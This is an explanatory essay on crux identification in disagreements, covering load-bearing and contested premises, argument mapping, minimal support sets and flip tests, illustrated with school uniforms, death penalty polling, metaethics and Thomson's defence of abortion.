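# Crux identification: finding the premise on which a disputed conclusion depends

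## What a crux is

A crux is a premise on which a disagreement depends. The parties differ about it, and at least one of them would reach a different conclusion without it. People claim to have found a crux whenever they say that a dispute "all turns on" some point. Crux identification means finding such premises and checking whether the dispute really depends on them. It draws on logic and the psychology of judgement.

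Suppose that Amir and Beth are governors of a secondary school. Amir thinks pupils should wear uniforms and Beth thinks they should not. According to the Education Policy Institute's *What do we know about school uniform policies and inclusion?*, which analyses the uniform policies of 16 English secondary schools, uniforms have been part of English education since the 1550s, and people commonly defend them as a "social leveller". *Reviewing School Uniform through a Public Health Lens*, a survey of the research, calls this idea "social camouflage" and lists it as a principal reason for uniforms, past and present. Opponents reply that uniforms cost money. The uniform items for one secondary pupil now average £442.

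The statement in dispute, that pupils should wear uniforms, is the conclusion. A premise is a statement that someone offers in support of a conclusion. Amir's favourite is that uniforms reduce class distinctions, and his argument, written out in full, has three premises:

- Uniforms reduce class distinctions between pupils.
- Pupils should wear whatever reduces class distinctions between them, unless wearing it does greater harm.
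- Wearing uniforms does no greater harm.
- Therefore, pupils should wear uniforms.

This argument is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Beth can agree that the argument is valid and still reject it, because a valid argument can have false premises.

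She may also reject a premise more or less firmly, and credences measure how firmly. A credence is the probability a person gives to a statement. Jackson, in *The relationship between belief and credence*, measures credence on a scale from 0 (complete confidence that the statement is false) to 1 (complete confidence that it is true), and reports a credence of about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. For example, Amir's credence that uniforms reduce class distinctions might be 0.8, and Beth's 0.2.

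### Load-bearing and contested

A premise is load-bearing if giving it up would change the conclusion even though everything else supporting the conclusion stayed in place. If Amir also believed that uniforms keep intruders out of the building, and thought this reason enough on its own, the premise about class would not be load-bearing, because he could give it up and still vote the same way.

Planners have used a similar idea for decades. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, a report by the research institute RAND for the US Army, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's plans. In a later book of the same name, Dewar called such assumptions "load-bearing" and distinguished this from how vulnerable they are to events. For example, a plan for a romantic dinner assumes that the other person is free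 that evening. The assumption is load-bearing whether the dinner is a first date or a spouse's birthday, but it is far more likely to fail on a first date.

In a dispute, a crux is a premise that is both load-bearing for at least one party and contested, meaning that the parties give it clearly different credences. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two conditions to a language model, treating its repeated answers to one question as the parties.

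Each combination of the two properties occurs in the uniform dispute:

| | Contested | Not contested |
|---|---|---|
| **Load-bearing for Amir** | Uniforms reduce class distinctions (a crux) | Uniforms do not eat pupils |
| **Not load-bearing for either governor** | Uniforms raise exam results | English schools have had uniforms since the 1550s |

The example of carnivorous uniforms comes from *A taxonomy of cruxes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Nearly everyone who favours uniforms would oppose them on learning that they ate people, so Amir's conclusion depends on the premise that they don't. But nobody disputes that premise, so it doesn't help explain why he and Beth vote differently. It also could change only Amir's mind, since Beth is unlikely to support uniforms on hearing that they don't eat people. Every conclusion depends on many premises like this. A short glossary entry by Bensinger,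 Arnold and gjm lists a few for the belief that it is raining, including "I'm not dreaming". A complete list of the premises a conclusion depends on would therefore be very long and mostly useless for locating a disagreement.

Exam results, by contrast, are not a crux for Amir. He wants uniforms because of class distinctions, and he would still want them if he came to think that exam results would stay the same. He and Beth could nevertheless argue at length about whether uniforms improve results. Eleven of the 16 schools in the Education Policy Institute's sample gave learning or attainment as a reason for their uniform. The Education Endowment Foundation's *School uniform*, a summary of research for teachers, found only eight studies good enough to include and rates the evidence on academic outcomes as extremely weak.

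The premises in the table are cruxes only for Amir and Beth. A third governor who cared only about discipline could disagree with Beth about class distinctions as strongly as Amir does, but that governor's position on uniforms would not depend on the premise. The phrase "the crux of the uniform debate" therefore omits whose crux it is.

### Four readings of "it hinges on P"

"The conclusion depends on P" can mean at least four things, and in the uniform dispute these meanings identify different premises as the crux.

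It may be a remark about logic, meaning that the argument needs P. If any one of Amir's three premises is removed, the other two no longer guarantee the conclusion, so on this reading the conclusion depends equally on all three. That includes the principle about what pupils should wear, which Beth accepts. But the conclusion may be true without a premise that the argument needs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that one cannot reject a conclusion just because a given argument for it is flawed, and uniforms might be a good idea for a reason Amir never thought of.

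More often the speaker is describing a person, and means that Amir would change his mind if he stopped believing P. This is close to the definition from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops and also uses school uniforms as its example. It says that B is a crux of your belief in A if learning that B is false would be enough to make you think A is false too. By this definition, Amir's crux concerns class distinctions, while Beth's is her belief that poorer families cannot afford uniforms. If she became convinced that every family could pay, she would vote for the uniform, if only because most parents want it. But persuading her that uniforms hide class differences would not change her vote. She would point out that schools send home pupils on free school meals for uniform breaches more than twice as often as their classmates (8% against 3%, in a survey that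 the Education Policy Institute cites).

On a looser reading, P is a crux if changing your mind about P changes your credence in the conclusion. Bensinger and colleagues define a crux by degree, as a belief such that changing your mind about it also changes your mind "a lot" about another belief. For example, Amir's credence that pupils should wear uniforms is 0.8. If he learned that the premise about class was false, it would drop to 0.2, and he would change sides. He also has a credence of 0.8 that uniforms reduce bullying. If he learned that they don't, his credence in the conclusion would drop to 0.6, so bullying matters to him, but he would still favour uniforms. (Learning that uniforms do reduce bullying could raise it only to 0.85, because his present 0.8 must be the average of his credences in the two cases, weighted by how likely he thinks each is.) Measures such as value of information,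 the expected drop in uncertainty about a conclusion from learning whether a premise is true, belong to this reading.

Premises can also form a crux together. If losing both the premise about bullying and another about discipline would take Amir below 0.5, the pair is a crux for him even though neither premise is one alone. *A taxonomy of cruxes* calls this a conjunctive crux and says that two parts are common, three less so, and ten implausible, because few people can keep that many in mind at once. CFAR is less strict and allows for someone with "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient".

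Finally, the speaker may mean that both parties would change their conclusions if they changed their minds about P. The premise about class doesn't qualify, because Beth would keep her view either way. Nor does the premise about cost, if Amir thinks the levelling is worth some hardship. The claim that uniforms leave poorer pupils better off overall might qualify. Amir believes it and would drop uniforms if it were false, while Beth disbelieves it and would accept them if it were true. Such a premise is called a double crux, as is the conversational method of looking for one. This one is not in Amir's written argument, so neither governor would find it by rereading that argument.

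### What people mistake for a crux

The most likely mistake is to pick the premise that people argue about most. American polls on the death penalty give some evidence here, because they have tested supporters' best-known factual premise, that the death penalty deters murder. When Gallup asked supporters in 1991 to suppose that new evidence showed this premise to be false, support fell from 76% to 52%. With a similar question in 1986, it fell from 70% to 51% (Radelet and Akers 1996, *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*). Radelet and Akers conclude that deterrence is a major factor in support. That looks right for just under a third of the 1991 supporters, but the rest said they would keep their view.

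Ellsworth and Ross (1983), in *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, got a starker result when they surveyed 500 residents of northern California. Respondents said that being wrong about deterrence would not influence their attitude, and they tended to endorse every reason on their own side, as one would expect if the attitude came before the reasons. Trends over time fit this too. Gross (1998), in *American Public Opinion on the Death Penalty*, notes that people often name deterrence as the main justification for the death penalty. Yet support rose through the 1970s while belief in deterrence stayed at about 60%, and support held steady in the 1990s while that belief fell, reaching 45% in 1997. National totals can hide individuals moving in opposite directions, and people can be wrong about how they would respond to new information. Still, it would be rash to assume that a typical supporter's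 view depended on deterrence just because so much of the argument was about it.

Uncertainty is also a poor guide to the crux. If Amir and Beth both have a credence of 0.5 that uniforms improve attendance, that may be the least certain claim in the discussion, yet they agree about it. If Amir had been at 0.95 on class distinctions and Beth at 0.05, both would have felt little doubt, but they would have disagreed about that premise more than before. Dewar's planners look for vulnerable assumptions to learn what might go wrong with a plan, whereas explaining a disagreement requires finding the premises on which two people differ.

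Asking people which premise matters most to them may not identify the crux, because the evidence is mixed on whether they know. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people choose repeatedly between hypothetical schools, inferred from the choices how much weight they gave each feature, and compared these weights with the ones people reported. The average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Measurement noise lowers these correlations, but in the first study simulated choosers with perfect self-knowledge still reached 0.79, compared with 0.52 for the real participants.

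Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a similar comparison and got much more encouraging results, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 for choices between homes to rent and 0.57 for films. Unlike most earlier work, their study allowed for people who use shortcuts, such as looking at only one feature. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, since Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people for each feature and Morris and colleagues across features for each person. Both studies also concern choices between options, and people may not know their own reasons in an argument as well as they know their taste in flats. It seems fair to treat Amir's statement of what matters most to him as decent evidence, and to check it. He may also mean something else by "important". He could call pupils' safety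 the most important thing in any school without thinking that uniforms have much to do with it.

That leaves the premise that first caused the belief. Perhaps Beth turned against uniforms at fifteen because she thought they squashed creativity. *A taxonomy of cruxes* uses the same worry to show how asking "why do I believe this?" can turn up a candidate, which one must then check by supposing it false. Beth might find that she stopped caring about creativity long ago and now opposes uniforms only because of their cost. A premise can also be a crux without having caused the belief. The essay describes a man who thought advertising destroys value and said he would change his mind if beer commercials turned out not to. Beer commercials had not caused his belief, but they were the case he was surest of, so if he was wrong about them he expected to be wrong in general.

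Misidentifying the crux wastes effort. CFAR describes fidgeting while someone spends ten minutes proving a side point that could never have changed your mind. As school governors, Amir and Beth could spend two years comparing exam results at schools with and without uniforms, adding a ninth study to the Education Endowment Foundation's eight. Whatever they found, Amir would still vote for the uniform and Beth against it.

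## Argument maps: which premises a conclusion needs

Before comparing anyone's exam results, Amir and Beth could set out their reasons in a diagram called an argument map and see which ones their conclusions need. The conclusion goes in a box at the top, the reasons go in boxes below, and lines join each reason to the claim it supports. In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder traces the idea to the nineteenth century but says it became popular only when software spared people the tedium of drawing the boxes by hand.

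### Building a map

The mapper first finds the conclusion, which can be hard even in a short text. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy describes giving students at the University of Melbourne a two-sentence letter to a newspaper. Its writer was responding to an academic's claim that Shakespeare was Italian, and asked whether Isaac Asimov, who set almost all his novels in outer space, was therefore a Martian. The students disagreed about the letter's conclusion, which its writer never states. It could be that Shakespeare was not Italian, or only that the settings of his plays don't show that he was. The comparison with Asimov supports the second, weaker claim much better.

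Next the mapper sorts the premises into reasons. Premises that support a conclusion only together are linked and count as one reason. For example, "Socrates is human" supports "Socrates is mortal" only when combined with "All humans are mortal". Other premises support a conclusion independently, as Amir's claims about class and about intruders do. Confusing linked premises with independent reasons was the most common mistake among Twardy's students. It matters for finding a crux because drawing the Socrates premises as separate reasons implies that if one failed, the other would still support the conclusion. *Linked Argumentation*, an entry from the French linguistics laboratory ICAR, gives the philosopher Douglas Walton's practical version of the distinction: an opponent can defeat a linked argument by refuting one premise, but has to answer independent arguments one at a time.

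People leave out premises that seem obvious to them, so the mapper has to add them, conventionally in square brackets. Twardy taught two rules for finding the missing premises, both devised by Neil Thomason. The Rabbit Rule is that you can't conclude something about rabbits if you haven't been talking about rabbits, so every meaningful term in the conclusion must appear in each reason for it. The Holding Hands rule is that every meaningful term in a premise must appear again, either in another premise of the same reason or in the conclusion.

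Twardy applies these rules to an editorial arguing that Australia should set up safe injecting rooms for heroin addicts because the rooms would cut deaths. Only the conclusion is about what Australia should do, so the Rabbit Rule requires another premise, that Australia should cut the death rate among addicts if it can do so without other significant social costs. That premise introduces social costs, so Holding Hands requires a further premise that the rooms have no such costs. An opponent of injecting rooms may well accept the editorial's only stated premise, that the rooms would cut deaths, and reject the unstated premise that they have no other significant social costs.

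The rules only match words, so they allow invalid arguments such as "Nothing beats a juicy steak, and a crust of bread beats nothing, so a crust of bread beats a juicy steak." Mappers also tend to supply stronger premises than the argument needs. When mapping a text on cognitive bias, some of Twardy's students filled a gap with the claim that people see what they expect, which describes delusion better than bias. The argument needed only the claim that people interpret ambiguous evidence in favour of their own position, so refuting the stronger premise would not have undermined it.

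Finally, the mapper attaches each objection to the premise it attacks. Beth's point that schools send home pupils on free school meals more often than their classmates counts against the premise that uniforms reduce class distinctions. Her point about cost counts against the premise that they do no greater harm. With these objections in place, and with the argument about intruders included, Amir's map looks like this:

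- Pupils should wear uniforms.
  - Reason: class
    - Uniforms reduce class distinctions between pupils.
      - Objection: schools send poorer pupils home for uniform breaches more than twice as often.
    - [Pupils should wear whatever reduces class distinctions between them, unless wearing it does greater harm.]
    - [Wearing uniforms does no greater harm.]
      - Objection: poorer families cannot afford them.
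  - Reason: security
    - Uniforms keep intruders out of the building.
    - [Pupils should wear whatever keeps intruders out of the building.]

Beth has attacked two of the premises about class but neither of the premises about security. If the map is accurate, she could persuade Amir on both points and still not get his vote.

### Minimal support sets

A minimal support set is a set of premises that suffices for the conclusion and no longer does if any member is removed. Researchers who study argument by computer use nearly the same definition for an argument itself. According to Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2024), in *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues*, a set of premises Φ is an argument for a claim φ if:

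- Φ entails φ;
- Φ is consistent (a contradictory set would entail everything);
- no smaller set taken from Φ entails φ.

Amir's map contains two minimal support sets, the three premises about class and the two about security. A premise is load-bearing if it belongs to every such set, because removing it then leaves too little on the map to support the conclusion. If even one set does without the premise, that set is still enough. Amir's two sets share no premises, so his conclusion has no load-bearing premise, even though each argument needs all of its own.

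A conclusion like this is overdetermined, meaning that two or more arguments support it and each is sufficient alone. Death penalty supporters who told Gallup they would keep their view even if the penalty had no deterrent effect may also have had more than one sufficient argument.

A conclusion supported by several arguments isn't necessarily overdetermined, because the arguments may share a premise. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, mentions a list of 367 ways to prove Pythagoras's theorem. All of them depend somewhere on the assumption that the triangle lies on a flat surface, since the theorem is false on a sphere.

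Practical arguments often share a premise about a proposal's downsides. Suppose Beth gets Amir to concede that even security doesn't justify unlimited harm. His second argument then needs another premise, that uniforms do less harm than the intruders would. Amir might base this premise, and the matching one about class, on a single belief that uniforms do hardly any harm. Both arguments would then depend on that belief, making it load-bearing. Since Beth disputes it, it would also be a crux, and the governors would have found it by filling in a bracket.

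Reasons can also be insufficient alone but sufficient together. If Amir had three partial reasons for uniforms, and any two would persuade him, his minimal support sets would be the three pairs. No reason belongs to all three, so none would be load-bearing.

Computer scientists meet the same structure when they search a set of contradictory requirements for conflicts. Adding the denial of Amir's conclusion to his map creates such a set, because premises that entail a conclusion contradict its denial. Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2017), in *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, warn that the number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of statements. They also point out that if removing one statement restores consistency, that statement must belong to every minimal conflict. Finding the premises the conclusion needs therefore takes much less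 computation than listing every conflict. A map with 20 premises needs only 20 checks, each of which removes one premise and tests whether the rest still entail the conclusion.

When the conclusion is overdetermined, an opponent has to list the minimal sets to find out which premises would have to fail together. Any collection that includes at least one member of every set will do, and logicians call this a hitting set. Against Amir's original map, Beth has to refute one of the three premises about class and one of the two about security, so she has six pairs to choose from. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025), a paper on automated reasoning, has an example in which the sets overlap. One contains C₁ and C₂, and the other contains C₁, C₃ and C₄. Removing C₁ breaks both. The alternative is to remove C₂ and either C₃ or C₄.

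Crossing a premise off a map is weaker than supposing it false, because the remaining premises may still imply it. Leaving security aside, Amir might also have written that uniforms hide which pupils own expensive clothes, and that whatever hides this reduces class distinctions. He could then cross out "uniforms reduce class distinctions" and still derive it from the two new premises. But if he supposed it false, he would have to give up at least one of them too, and his argument would fail. A flip test, which supposes the premise false, can therefore reveal a dependence that crossing out misses.

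### Statements that cannot all be true

A map has one conclusion at the top, and the parties to a philosophical dispute may not agree on which statement belongs there. They can instead list the statements side by side. Rescher (2009), in *The Nature of Apories*, calls such a list an apory, or aporetic cluster, if its members are plausible one by one but cannot all be true. One of his examples concerns a stick:

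- We should believe our eyes.
- Our eyes tell us that the stick is bent.
- We should believe our hands.
- Our hands tell us that the stick is straight.

Any three of these could be true together, but not all four. For the same reason, checking claims in pairs can miss a conflict, as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) shows for claims that computers collect from documents. We have to give up at least one of the four, but logic doesn't determine which. Rescher advises giving up whichever is least plausible, but people judge plausibility differently.

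Negating the conclusion of a valid argument turns the argument into a cluster. The cluster for Amir's argument about class contains his three premises and the claim that it is not the case that pupils should wear uniforms. Amir rejects that claim, while Beth accepts it and rejects the premise that uniforms reduce class distinctions. A parent who thinks pupils should wear whatever they like could accept that premise and reject the principle about what pupils should wear.

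Michael Smith used this layout to organise much of the philosophy of ethics. His 1994 book *The Moral Problem* takes its title from three theses that seem to conflict, and Smith (2023), in *The Refined Moral Problem*, restates them. In simpler words:

1. Moral judgements express beliefs about objective matters of fact.
2. Someone who judges an action to be right is, other things being equal, motivated to do it.
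3. Motivation takes a desire as well as a belief about how to satisfy it, and beliefs and desires are separate things.

Suppose Beth judges that it is right to give to famine relief. By thesis 1, her judgement is a belief. By thesis 2, the judgement brings some motivation to give. But by thesis 3, motivation needs a desire, and no belief comes with a desire attached. Philosophers have responded by rejecting different theses:

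| School | Rejects | Resulting view |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cognitivists, such as A. J. Ayer | Thesis 1 | Moral judgements do not express beliefs about facts |
| Externalists, such as Philippa Foot | Thesis 2 | A person can judge an action right and feel no pull towards it |
| Anti-Humeans, such as John McDowell | Thesis 3 | Some beliefs can motivate without a separate desire |

The table also suggests where each pair of schools should look for a crux. On Smith's reading, non-cognitivists such as Ayer argue that moral judgements motivate and beliefs alone do not, so moral judgements are not beliefs. Foot would deny that moral judgements always motivate, so her crux with Ayer is the first premise. McDowell would accept that premise but say that beliefs alone sometimes motivate, so his crux with Ayer is the second.

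This assumes that Ayer had no other argument. But he also held that a statement states no fact if no observation could test it, and he thought no observation could test moral judgements. If that was enough for him, he would have rejected thesis 1 even if he had accepted Foot's view of motivation.

Smith keeps all three theses and says that they only appear to conflict. On his account, to judge an action right is to believe that we would all want to do it if we were fully rational. Rationality then requires anyone with this belief to have a matching desire, though the two are separate and an irrational person can have one without the other. J. L. Mackie, who thought that moral judgements are systematically false, could accept this account of what they mean. Smith thinks he and Mackie disagree about whether fully rational people would converge on the same desires. The three theses include no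 claim about this, so someone who looked for the crux only among them would miss it.

Alexander Miller and Seth Whittington have proposed a different list, partly to make room for Mackie. Their version of thesis 1 separates the claims that some moral judgement expresses a belief, that it is true and that it is justified. Smith grants that this helps to place Mackie's view, but objects that their rewritten thesis 2 no longer explains why non-cognitivists became non-cognitivists. So a list can sort positions neatly and still give the wrong premises for them.

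### Whether mapping helps people reason

Most research on argument mapping has tested it as a way of teaching critical thinking. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) compared 105 Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in mapping philosophical texts with 56 who did not. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, before and after. The seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. A grader who didn't know who had written each essay also scored 15 seminar essays 0.87 standard deviations higher, on average, than 44 essays from a lecture course.

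The students were not randomly assigned to the two groups, though, and those in the seminar spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, with individual feedback. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the maps from the effect of so much practice.

Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart (2011), in *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping*, compared mapping with hierarchical outlining in a smaller trial. They allocated 81 psychology students to eight weeks of training in one of the two methods or to a control group. Compared with the control group, the mappers afterwards did better on evaluation and inductive reasoning, and the outliners did better on analysis and inductive reasoning. The mappers and outliners did not differ significantly. A trial this small could easily miss a modest difference, but its results are no reason to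 prefer boxes and arrows to an indented list like Amir's.

van Gelder reports larger gains. He pooled 26 before-and-after studies of one-semester courses and found an average improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. He sets this against 0.11 for an ordinary semester at university and 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general. Since he developed the approach himself, one might suspect that his enthusiasm did some of the work. Twardy, a sceptic from another university who took over the teaching, still got 0.72 from his class, compared with about 0.8 for van Gelder's.

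The choice of test is a bigger worry. Most earlier studies used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues say that when recent studies gave students both this test and LSAT questions, the gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large. Van Gelder also concedes that nobody had run a large randomised trial comparing mapping with other teaching. *Charting the field* (2025) still finds little good validation. Of the 45 studies it reviews, 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than 50 participants.

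These results concern general reasoning and don't establish that mapping helps people find cruxes. The LSAT comes closest to testing that skill, because it includes questions about which assumption an argument requires, but the gain at Princeton was for the test as a whole.

### Scott Alexander's objection

In Astral Codex Ten's *Your Attempt To Solve Debate Will Not Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander explains why he always turns down grant applications for argument-mapping projects. Even if COVID lockdowns hurt the economy, he argues, it doesn't follow that they are bad. One would also need to know how much they hurt it, what other harms and benefits they have, and how to compare them. Someone could still object that lockdowns violate civil rights, regardless of how that comparison turns out. Alexander doubts that adding more boxes to the map would help, because "this lockdown is a bad idea"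 ought to have a probability, and a map presents it as the last line of a proof. He thinks this trains people to look for one faulty step, when real disputes seldom have one.

Suppose a valid argument has three premises, each with a credence of 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all three are true is 0.8³, or about 0.51, and a fourth such premise would lower it to about 0.41. Someone who marks every premise on the map "probably true" will still be inclined to mark the conclusion the same way.

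A defender of maps can answer that the lockdown example is a bad map, because going from "hurts the economy" to "is bad" breaks the Rabbit Rule. Twardy's map of the editorial on injecting rooms has bracketed premises about other drawbacks, which are the kind of premise Alexander finds missing, and the civil rights objection could be added as a separate argument. I don't think this is a complete answer.

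 The repaired map ends up with a box for "the benefits outweigh the costs", and most of the dispute takes place inside that box.

Mappers can also add numbers. The software that Cullen and colleagues used lets people thicken a line to mark stronger evidence, and Tang and colleagues attach a probability to each argument. Hitchcock describes a formula, due to Selinger, for combining independent arguments. It grades acceptability from 0 to 1, with ½ for a claim that is neither acceptable nor unacceptable. If two arguments separately give a conclusion the grades x and y, both above ½, then together they give it

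2x + 2y − 2xy − 1.

Two arguments graded ¾ each therefore raise the conclusion to ⅞, and losing one lowers it only to ¾. John Pollock doubted that independent arguments add up at all. He gave the conclusion the grade of its strongest argument, which here is ¾ with or without the other. Hitchcock regards this as an unsettled clash of intuitions, so anyone who puts numbers on a map also has to choose how to combine them.

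Alexander also observes that people who lose a factual point are usually happy to drop it and carry on arguing on other grounds. Overdetermined conclusions would produce this behaviour, and a map is useful for dealing with them. Beth could see from Amir's map that she would have to answer the point about intruders as well as the one about class. A map would help less with Alexander's example of a panel on AI risk, where the disagreement need not involve a false premise. As best the panelists could explain it, some gave a lot of weight to a theoretical argument for an intelligence explosion, while others distrusted such arguments and expected things to change slowly, as they usually do.

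### One text, several maps

Careful people can map the same text differently, and the choice of map can determine whether the conclusion needs a particular premise. Yu (2025), in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*, discusses an argument from James Freeman that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. One mapper may treat the suit and the hair as linked, and another may treat them as independent signs. If the suit turns out to be dry, the argument fails on the linked map, but on the other map the hair still gives the conclusion some support.

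Yu lists five tests that theorists have used to tell linked premises from independent ones. Four of them involve supposing that one premise is false or unproven and judging how much support the conclusion still has. Anyone who uses these four must work out what happens when a premise fails before drawing the map, so they can't learn it from the map. Hitchcock makes a similar complaint, and argues that in some cases there may be no fact about which structure an argument has.

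The swimmer example also shows an assumption behind minimal support sets, that adding a premise never destroys support. This is true of logical entailment but not of ordinary evidence. A wet swimsuit suggests that its owner has been swimming, but it no longer does if we add the premise that the suit just came out of the washing machine.

Mapping can still turn up a premise worth examining. Twardy spent over an hour mapping David Hume's argument that we have no impression of a necessary connection between cause and effect. He thought he already understood it, but he had never asked whether its reasons formed a chain or supported the conclusion independently. The part he mapped was mostly a chain, so losing any link would break it, and one link was the notorious premise that whatever we can conceive is possible. That premise is therefore a good proposed crux for someone who accepts Hume's conclusion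 on these grounds. A particular reader may also have reasons that Hume never wrote down, so we would have to ask them whether they would give up the conclusion without the premise.

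## The flip test: changing one premise and asking again

An argument map shows the reasons someone has written down, but people often have others. To find out whether Amir's vote depends on his belief about class distinctions, Beth has to ask how he would vote if that belief were false. In this kind of question, called a flip test, a person (or a language model) supposes the opposite of what they believe about a premise and sees whether their conclusion changes.

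### Running the test

The governors should first word the premise and the conclusion so that it is clear what denying each one means. If Amir supposes that uniforms don't "reduce class distinctions", he may be imagining that they make no difference, or that they make things worse. "Uniforms make it harder for our pupils to tell who is poor" is better, because it is false if the pupils can still tell just as easily. For the conclusion, Amir should test "I will vote for the uniform" rather than "I'm in favour of uniforms", because he might approve of uniforms in principle but still vote against this one.

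They then agree which of Amir's other beliefs stay fixed. He keeps his belief about intruders, since the test is whether he still reaches his conclusion without the one about class. But if his other beliefs still imply the one about class, as the two about expensive clothes did, he has to give up at least one of those too.

Amir now supposes the premise is false and votes again. Beth writes the new vote beside his original one and, if it hasn't changed, asks him why. If he says, "I'd still want to keep intruders out," she knows which premise to try next.

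Then they swap. Beth doesn't believe the premise about class, so she supposes that it is true. Her vote stays the same at first and changes only when she flips her premise about cost.

If no single flip changes someone's vote, they can flip two premises together. Amir's conclusion is overdetermined, so he has to flip a premise about class together with one about intruders. Trying every pair soon becomes tedious without a map to narrow the choice, since 20 premises make 190 pairs.

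### Supposing false, dropping and granting

A flip test supposes that the premise is false, but it is easy to suppose only that it is uncertain. Someone who leaves a mushroom alone because they believe it is poisonous might eat it if they believed it was harmless, but would still leave it alone if they were unsure. Similarly, someone who thinks it wrong to destroy anything that has a fair chance of being a person would still oppose abortion if they became unsure whether a fetus is a person, but perhaps not if they became sure that it isn't. Replying "I'd be less certain about that" therefore doesn't yet answer a flip test.

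Someone who rejects a premise can also grant it for argument's sake, to see whether an opponent's conclusion follows from it. Formally, this is the same as supposing the premise true. But it tests whether the premise is enough to establish the opponent's conclusion, whereas supposing a premise false tests whether someone who believes it can still reach their conclusion without it. A premise can fail one of these tests and pass the other, as the debate about abortion shows.

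### Abortion and the personhood of the fetus

People often say that the morality of abortion turns on whether the fetus is a person. Thomson (1971), in *A Defense of Abortion*, observed that both sides argued as if it did. Opponents of abortion spent most of their time establishing that the fetus is a person, and many defenders relied on denying it. Her own view was that a newly fertilised ovum is no more a person than an acorn is an oak tree, though she thought the fetus probably becomes a person well before birth. She nevertheless granted that it is a person from conception and looked at what follows:

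- Every person has a right to life.
- The fetus is a person.
- A person's right to life outweighs a woman's right to decide what happens in and to her body.
- Therefore, abortion is impermissible.

To test this argument, Thomson asks you to imagine waking up next to a famous violinist who has a fatal kidney ailment. Only you have the right blood type, so the Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you and plugged his circulatory system into yours. If you unplug yourself now, he will die, but in nine months he will have recovered. It would be kind to stay, but Thomson denies that you have to. She then imagines the hospital director insisting that you stay for the rest of your life, because the violinist is a person and his right to life outweighs your right over your body. She expects you to find this outrageous.

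The violinist is clearly a person with a right to life, but Thomson argues that needing your kidneys to live doesn't give him a right to use them, just as she would have no right to the touch of Henry Fonda's hand even if nothing else could save her. An opponent of abortion therefore has to show that the fetus has a right to use the woman's body, or that killing it is unjust for some other reason. As Boonin (1997) explains Thomson's thesis, even if every fetus is a person with a right to life, that alone doesn't show that abortion is impermissible.

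If Thomson is right, the fetus's personhood is not enough to establish her opponents' conclusion, but it may still be necessary for it. Someone who opposes abortion only because persons have a right to life would presumably stop opposing it if they decided that the fetus was not a person, and the violinist example doesn't change that.

Some of Thomson's own judgements may even depend on personhood. She supposes that the fetus is a person and imagines a pregnancy that lasts only an hour and carries no risk. She thinks that refusing to continue it would be indecent, though not unjust, even after rape. If the fetus were more like an acorn, it's hard to see what would be indecent about refusing. So whether personhood is a crux for her depends on which conclusion one tests. It isn't a crux for the claim that women may refuse to make large sacrifices, but it could be one for a claim about very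 small sacrifices.

TheCollector's *Judith Jarvis Thomson* sets out the critics' objection that the violinist case resembles, at most, a pregnancy due to rape. Thomson answers that the opponents she has in mind make no exception for rape, so the case of rape is enough to refute their argument. But the objection leads to a more serious one, called the responsibility objection. A woman who has sex knowing that she might become pregnant is partly responsible for the fetus being there, and perhaps this gives the fetus a right to her body that the violinist doesn't have to yours.

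Thomson replies with more cases. If you open a window and a burglar climbs in, he doesn't gain a right to stay because you knew about burglars. A person who grew in your carpet from a drifting "people-seed" wouldn't gain that right either, if you had fitted the best mesh screens you could buy and one was defective. Thomson concedes that the objection might show that some abortions are unjust, but she leaves open which ones. Critics can also say that a woman has a special responsibility for the fetus because she is its mother. Thomson thinks parents have such a responsibility only if they take it on, for instance by bringing a baby home. She mentions that the law makes both parents support their children, but she doesn't explain how this fits with her view.

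These critics may agree with her about personhood and still dispute how one person comes to owe another the use of their body. The source of that obligation is therefore a better candidate for the crux between them.

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, argues from the other side of the debate without relying on personhood. He claims that killing you or me is wrong because it deprives us of all the experiences, projects and enjoyments that would have made up our future. Since a typical fetus has a similar future, he concludes that killing it is also seriously wrong, except perhaps in rare cases.

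He supports this account of killing by arguing that it explains why killing is among the worst of crimes and fits what dying people think they are losing. It also straightforwardly explains why it is wrong to kill babies, which he thinks accounts based on personhood cannot do. If people defend abortion on the ground that a fetus is not yet a person, and their standard for being a person also excludes newborns, they will need another reason not to kill newborns.

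If Marquis is right, an opponent of abortion could lose the argument about personhood and still keep the conclusion. One can even accept Thomson's main point and still oppose abortion. *The Ethics of Abortion*, a textbook chapter, rejects the argument from a right to life and then defends an argument against abortion based on the loss of a valuable future.

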